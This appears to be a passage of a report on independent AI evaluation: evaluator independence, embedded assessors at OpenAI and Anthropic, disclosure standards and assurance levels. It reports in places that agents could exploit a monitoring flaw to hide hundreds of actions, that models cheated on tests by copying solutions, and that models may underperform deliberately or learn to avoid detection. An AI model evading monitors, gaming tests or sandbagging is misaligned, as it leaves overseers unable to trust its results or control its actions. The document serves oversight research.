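METR's assurance covers the changes it made in response to the review. Evaluators who expect a review may also write more cautiously from the start, perhaps without noticing. Wijk and colleagues admitted to a similar effect, saying that concern for future investigations had affected some of their drafting.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

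METR's note explains one arrangement after the fact, while AEF-1 is meant to set terms for all such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the standard in December 2025 under the full title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use the standard.

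In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the main clauses on independence to criticise them. The clause on control, Section 2.2, reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer. Taken literally, the clause forbids control but not payment. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from a developer could meet the condition, but one that gets 80% probably could not, since the developer could close it down by ending the contract.

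Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its more specific questions cover financial stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator (item 3), and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (item 5). Disclosing these ties lets readers decide how much they matter.

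SecureBio's disclosure shows that the standard can help even when an evaluation falls short of it. SecureBio could not make OpenAI give it 20 days, but readers of the disclosure will know it had four days.

The Forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

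| Subject | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control for evaluators; no ownership or governance by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings |
| Range of views | Several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to report where they disagree |
| Openness | Direct communication with the company's board, and publication of findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process |
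| Retaliation | Protection against lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering result |
| Access | The same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with staff |

The letter allows developers to pay evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on what the evaluators find. A fixed fee meets that condition, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still feel some pressure to report favorable results.

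The letter also allows redaction to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. The intellectual property exception is broad, because a company could apply it to almost anything about how it trains its models. The time limit is a useful restraint, since evidence that is commercially sensitive this year may not be in two years.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, whose organisations could benefit from the access demanded in the letter. All signed in a personal capacity. These organisations' interest is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but people who have done this work also know best which restrictions hinder it.

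### Bak-Coleman's objections

In the first of two critical posts, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's twelve member organisations are too close to the industry. Wealthy people who invest in AI companies also give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would react if charities with similar ties to oil companies paid the evaluators of those companies. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he answered them in his second post.

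He first objects that the question about employment covers only people who *simultaneously* work for the developer, so it misses someone who left last month, recently worked there as a consultant or is hoping for a job. The wording of item 5 supports his objection. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

He gives three cases. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to GPT-4o's system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but this did not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

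The general clause in section 2.4 weakens the objection somewhat. Talks about a job are plainly a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator who didn't disclose them would break the clause even though no specific question covers them. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers anyway. But a checklist is supposed to prompt people who would otherwise forget something or prefer not to mention it. Adding recent work and jobs under discussion to item 5 would take only a few words.

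Banning evaluators who have worked for AI companies would be harder to justify than requiring them to disclose that work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that this probably means their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess. Excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past four years might leave too few people able to do the work. Excluding someone who is negotiating for a job with one is easier to justify, because the team can usually replace one person.

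Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitor. He is right about the sentence he quotes. His example is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, item 3 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so his example shows a tie that AEF-1 would permit, not evidence that anyone has misused it. A competitor's influence would tend to make a report harsher, which is less likely to hide a danger but could still mislead readers.

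Medicine has a stricter precedent. Two American heart associations allow a guideline panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer to join the discussion but not to vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly let a member with a conflict of interest explain the technical details and have others write the conclusions.

Bak-Coleman's other objections concern family and friends, the evaluators' donors, and future access. In an invented example, an evaluator has given his shares in the tested company to his sister and worries that he won't be invited back if he writes a critical report. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would reveal either fact, though the general clause should cover the shares. According to NPR, METR has at least disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

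Disclosure does little about the conflict of interest that comes from wanting future access. Every evaluator that depends on invitations has this conflict, so even if they all disclose it, readers can't tell which of them it influenced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. The letter's condition on retaliation addresses the same problem, but a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason.

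An evaluator can still refuse to issue an assessment under its name. In February 2026, Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research* page, which lists its evaluations of AI models. Publishing a refusal is useful because readers might otherwise assume that Apollo had looked at the model and found nothing wrong.

### The first embedded evaluators

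In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership of this kind, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to NPR, Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and the two companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. If that work is significant, the partnership fails the letter's condition on independence. Even with a fixed fee for the evaluation, Accenture could lose business if its evaluators published something that put customers off Claude.

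OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

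Access to the system clearly improved the test, since outsiders could hardly have found such flaws without it. But the terms limited what readers learned. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI, and the public saw only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

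| Assessor | What it will study | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
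| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The four assessors have different jobs, and only some of those jobs are independent checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's claims from those that supplement its expertise. Goodfire's work mostly supplements OpenAI's expertise. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but thezvi thinks it looks like contract work, and it is not outside confirmation that the models are safe. Transluce's task is closer to what OpenAI elsewhere calls a methodology review, because Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests.

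OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine, but METR can set its own priorities within that run and decide which searches and experiments to do. OpenAI chose the largest run, which is sensible if size makes new kinds of misconduct more likely. It acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, which could have found problems that arise outside that run.

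Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the six researchers will see relevant code, data and training results, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold or redact information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

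Another term allows Apollo to publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records, if they fall within the agreed scope, or ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, and readers will at least know that information is missing, though they may not learn what it is.

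### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics compared the November terms with that promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who observed that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

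Von Arx wants employees to tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. A short list of approved staff can prevent this even if the developer chooses the list honestly. Suppose five of 100 relevant employees know about a fault, and the developer makes ten of the 100 available, chosen at random. There is a 58% chance that none of the ten knows about the fault. Evaluators can improve their chances by asking for particular people, which Apollo may do, but they need to know whom to ask for.

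Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A company has good reason to check the backgrounds of people who will handle its secrets, but it could also use a right of approval to keep out a capable critic. Misuse would be easier to notice if OpenAI had to give a reason for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of rejections.

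Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He wrote that embedded auditing fails if auditors are "hired to do a specific job" instead of getting an employee's access. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

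OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

That defence is reasonable for the questions OpenAI has agreed to, because an assessor studying one training run doesn't need every Slack message in the company. The defence is much weaker for the September promise, because the kind of access an employee has is valuable for finding questions that nobody has agreed on. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

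### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much broader access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, while it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was given data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

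Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on the company's own index of benchmarks, and attributed the difference to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR needed unpublished data from Anthropic to produce the higher figure, so readers cannot check it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether it had relied on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

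The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but other experts might have drawn a different conclusion from this data.

Some features of the report suggest that Anthropic did not dictate it. METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, and KSL quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A developer that controlled the text would probably have cut that sentence. The speed-up itself is weaker evidence because, although it is awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, Anthropic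 was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed it.

The result also seems to have surprised METR's team, who saw the evidence and had not expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Their change of mind makes the conclusion somewhat more convincing than if they had found what they predicted, though readers still can't tell whether the hidden evidence justified it. METR was least confident about its finding that no major bottleneck would stop further progress within 12 months, and Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

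### Deeper access and confidentiality

Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outside testing needs embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Less than two months later, Apollo accepted narrower terms from OpenAI and described them as an ambitious first step.

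METR's Sol report gives another reason to see how a model was trained. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves less, either its training has improved its conduct or it has learned to avoid detection. Tests of the finished model may give the same results in both cases. METR therefore thinks evaluators need deep access to internal systems to tell which has happened.

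These arguments are strong for questions about hidden misconduct, but they don't apply to every evaluation. SecureBio can measure what a model knows about biology without reading the developer's messages, and another 16 days would probably help it more than those messages would.

Developers have good reasons for secrecy too. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR's pilot at OpenAI ended on 11 August, and its assessment of Anthropic began the next day. Even a scrupulous researcher who moved between two such projects could not forget what the first company had shown them. In a Google-supported analysis of the security risks of outside access, the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) recommends a common set of access levels that evaluators and developers can match to those risks.

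Publication can also create a danger. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. That is plausible, but McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell how much evidence was withheld for each reason.

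Confidentiality justifies limits on what evaluators can take out of the building better than limits on what they can examine inside it. OpenAI's rule about devices in the summer pilot let researchers examine internal code while making it hard to take any away. Secrecy can also protect evaluators, because a developer can't train its model on test questions it can't see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

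When evidence really is too sensitive to publish, the developer could show the unredacted report to a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer and bound by the same secrecy terms. That evaluator could publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the redactions removed anything only because it was embarrassing. Readers would still rely on people they can't check, but no longer on a single organisation that hopes the developer will invite it back.

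## Proposed rules for disclosing help

Most readers cannot question the evaluators or inspect the tested system, so they depend on the published report to learn what help went into a result. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models work out what went wrong in laboratory procedures. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

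OpenAI's report did state the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. The two tests also used slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A hacking test lacks internal validity if the model copied the flag, and it lacks external validity if the model had none of the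 tools real attackers have. A result is reproducible if another team can repeat the test and get much the same answer.

The Code also calls for elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could achieve. These testing rules also affect what developers have to write down, since nobody can reproduce a test without knowing the harness, the settings and the number of attempts. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not see all these details.

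US government guidance is voluntary. CAISI invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, its draft guideline for automated benchmarks, until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES based its July 2026 guidance on that draft and refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on settings, scoring and agent harness design.

NAAIMES deals mostly with the records evaluators should keep. It advises them to save full logs of both the tested system and any AI judge, to save the exact version of the evaluation code, and to label each run as debugging, development or final testing. If a team made 20 runs and published the best, the labels would show whether it had planned that run as the final one. These records help outside readers only if the evaluators share them.

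In its advice on cheating, CAISI recommends that benchmark designers list the tools, internet access and rules that apply to each benchmark, so that evaluators do not have to guess. It also encourages evaluators to share transcripts. SWE-bench, for example, publishes transcripts from the agents on its leaderboard. After people discovered that models could find bug fixes in a project's stored history, others could use those transcripts to measure the effect on scores. A description of the methods would not have been enough, because nobody knew about the loophole when the agents ran.

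### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more detailed standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria, most of them with a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit.

For elicitation, a report should at least state how evaluators prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and harness it had. For full credit, it must also give the time and token limits and the sampling settings, and explain how the evaluators designed the prompts. The report should also state which safeguards were active, how hard the evaluators tried to get around them, and how much refusals affected the result, if they did.

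If an AI judge marked the answers, the report should identify the model, any changes to it, and its instructions. It should also state whether anyone compared the judge with human experts or another AI judge, and how well they agreed. McCaslin and colleagues accept a correlation as a measure of agreement. In their fictional example, a judge's scores correlate at about 0.8 with those of three experts on 192 answers. A correlation is useful, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too generous, because a judge that added ten points to every expert score would still have a perfect correlation.

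STREAM also asks for results under alternative conditions. In another fictional example, a model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, more resources, and the best of five runs. The last step changes two things at once, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

A report can meet the STREAM standard even if the evaluation it describes is poor. One of STREAM's sample answers describes evaluators who generate five responses to each question and keep the one with the highest score. If they used the answer key to choose it, the score overstates what a user could get, however clear the description is. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM rates the quality of reporting, not of the tests.

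Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied at least partly. None of the reports met the other seven, which included a detailed account of elicitation. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another.

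All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and the reports they reviewed were published before it. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so most others were probably worse. Newer reports may be better. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives one biology score both with refusals counted as wrong and with them counted as right.

### OpenAI's playbook

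OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state their claim first, then choose a harness to suit it. For a claim about ability, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably choose. For a comparison, they should keep the tasks, scoring, budget and harnesses the same. For a claim about safeguards, they should test the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

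The report should then give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. It should also explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the model's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about six after METR accounted for cheating. A reader who saw only one figure would not know how much the result depended on how METR treated cheating.

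OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $250 on average. An attacker might gladly pay that, although a 2% success rate sounds harmless. The calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

OpenAI advises evaluators to present a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget. In one AISI hacking test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off.

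The playbook is less neutral about harnesses. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding product. This makes sense when the claim is about what OpenAI's customers could do. But the playbook also suggests using Codex's command-line version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' systems. Anyone can inspect that software, but it may still suit OpenAI's models best. Evaluators could check this by repeating the comparison in another developer's harness.

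The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is much less specific. It calls for clear documentation, comprehensive results and openness about limitations, but it mainly describes Forum members' practices and gives no list of facts to report. An evaluator could follow its advice and still leave out the number of attempts.

### The documents compared

| Document | Status | Help for the tested system | Help for the evaluator |
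|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding Act, voluntary Code | Realistic elicitation; valid and reproducible tests | Validity and reproducibility also apply to scoring |
| CAISI's draft guideline | Voluntary guidance, in draft | Settings, harnesses and test environments | Scoring methods |
| NAAIMES's guidance | Voluntary guidance | Settings tried and discarded, number of trials, safeguards | Logs of AI judges, and checks against human labels |
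| CAISI's advice on cheating | Voluntary guidance | Permitted tools, internet access and rules for each benchmark | How evaluators reviewed transcripts, and the transcripts where possible |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Voluntary standard | Prompts, tools, harness, budget, runs, safeguards and refusals | AI judge's identity, instructions and agreement with experts |
| OpenAI's playbook | Proposal from a developer | Harness, tools, budget, attempts and safeguards | How evaluators checked for cheating and other distortions |
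| Frontier Model Forum's report | Description of industry practice | General documentation only | General documentation only |

The documents overlap most on harnesses, attempts and safeguards. CAISI is the most specific about internet access, and STREAM about AI judges. An evaluator who wants a complete report therefore needs to combine several of the documents.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose an imaginary developer publishes this sentence about its model, Heron: "With standard tools and automated grading, Heron solved 62% of our 50 security tasks." Each task asks the model to find a flaw in a program and explain how to exploit it. The sentence may be true, but a reader would need these facts to interpret it:

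| Missing fact | Full answer | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and internet | A command line, software downloads and 20 approved websites | CAISI, STREAM, OpenAI |
| Attempts | Five per task, with one success enough; 38% of single attempts succeeded | NAAIMES, STREAM, OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Filters off but refusals on; Heron refused four tasks every time | NAAIMES, STREAM, OpenAI |
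| Cheating | Heron copied a published solution in two of the tasks it solved | CAISI, OpenAI |
| AI judge | Another company's model, correct on all 60 answers that experts checked | NAAIMES, STREAM |
| Human help | An engineer named the faulty file in three other tasks that Heron solved | No specific rule |
| AI-written analysis | Heron sorted its own failures and drafted the findings | No specific rule |

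Heron solved 31 tasks, three with hints and two by copying solutions. Excluding those five leaves 26, or 52%. Heron might have solved some of the five without help, so its unaided success rate with five attempts is between 52% and 62%. Someone who stole the model and removed its refusals might also solve the four tasks it refused, which would raise the upper limit to 70%. The 38% figure is more relevant to a company that needs Heron to succeed the first time, but it may be too high because it includes attempts with hints or copied solutions.

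Some outside hacking tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards, as OpenAI (2026) explains, but this is easy to overlook in a summary. One sentence saying that the filters were off would keep readers from assuming that the result describes the public version.

### Help that the rules leave out

None of the documents has a specific rule about help from people during a run. One of STREAM's fictional examples describes evaluators who break a complex task into a series of questions, but the checklist has no item on whether anyone stepped in after the test had started. A suitable rule would require evaluators to report how many runs a person intervened in, what the person contributed, and the score without those runs.

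The rules on AI-written analysis are also incomplete. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check AI transcript scanners against human labels, and CAISI encourages them to describe how they reviewed transcripts. But no rule specifically covers a tested model that debugs its own test or writes up the findings. Readers know that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 helped evaluate themselves only because Wijk et al. and Anthropic chose to disclose it.

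The most detailed guidance also omits whole types of test. NAAIMES leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests and uplift trials. It says many of its practices suit tests of agents, but that such tests raise further problems. The network plans to give agents particular attention next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). STREAM's criteria cover only chemical and biological benchmarks, although STREAM offers some preliminary advice on uplift trials. OpenAI says its playbook does not settle how to test models' tendencies.

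Small differences in wording can greatly change the results of tests of a model's tendencies, as they did in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. A report on such tests should reproduce the relevant instructions in full, along with any automated replies the model received. It should also disclose whether the evaluators chose the situations because they expected misconduct.

The documents in the table also say little about the help that evaluators themselves accept from developers, which is the subject of AEF-1.

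### The limits of disclosure

Publishing the tasks and their answers can spoil later tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and its designers publish full transcripts for 20 of them. A later model would solve 40% of the tasks without having seen any answers, but it saw the 20 transcripts in training and gets all of those tasks right. It also solves 32 of the other 80, so it scores 52%. The designers can avoid this by leaving the published tasks out of later scores. CAISI recommends sharing a representative subset so that outsiders can check the evaluation while the remaining tasks stay secret. Reed and colleagues make a similar case for publishing a single example question from a private test.

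Some details could also help people cause harm. A complete and correct answer to a question about modifying a pathogen would be dangerous, and so would a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues show how an evaluator can black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in a question but leave enough for readers to see how difficult it is.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that both sides need confidentiality and that existing methods protect evaluators particularly poorly.

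The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose an evaluation's purpose, methods, tested configuration and uncertainty, but withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the test. AISI's examples of such details include datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats and what evaluators have learned about bypassing safeguards.

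The risk of helping attackers or letting later models cheat is a strong reason to keep a test's content secret, but a much weaker reason to hide its conditions. Attackers gain very little from knowing that a model had five attempts, internet access and no filters, and a later model can't use those facts to cheat. Evaluators should normally publish the conditions even when they can't publish any of the questions. The main exception is an elicitation method that amounts to instructions for an attack.

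Developers could abuse selective disclosure if they alone decide what is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The body could confirm, for example, that the elicitation was thorough without describing the methods. Readers would have to trust the body's judgement, but would not have to rely entirely on the developer's.

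Even complete disclosure doesn't repair a flawed test. Suppose evaluators kept no transcripts but disclose that walkthroughs were available online in every run. Readers know the score may be too high, but nobody can say by how much. The evaluators need to block the walkthroughs and run the test again.

### Four levels of assurance

When the evidence has to stay private, someone other than the developer can examine it and publish a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

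| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and a little internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | Already feasible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to internal systems, samples of training records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
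| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, weaknesses unknown to the whole industry | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Little of significance, if the methods work | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues set the dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, the proposal has contributors from organisations that could gain work from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

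A level describes confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the system, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They can report, for example, that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, but they cannot report that the company hid nothing. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, which can reveal that it published only its best results, and they check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

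Some recent evaluations don't fit into one level. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were well short of the few weeks typical of AAL-1. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but METR was studying the pace of research, not auditing all of Anthropic's safety practices. An audit may also last for months while the developer chooses which staff the auditors can meet. A report should state the duration, access and scope separately, because a single level can hide a weakness in any of them.

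Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. If a developer gives a model a new harness or removes a filter, an earlier finding may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. An auditor can make this workable by listing the tools, safeguards and other conditions the finding depends on, so that readers can tell when one has changed.
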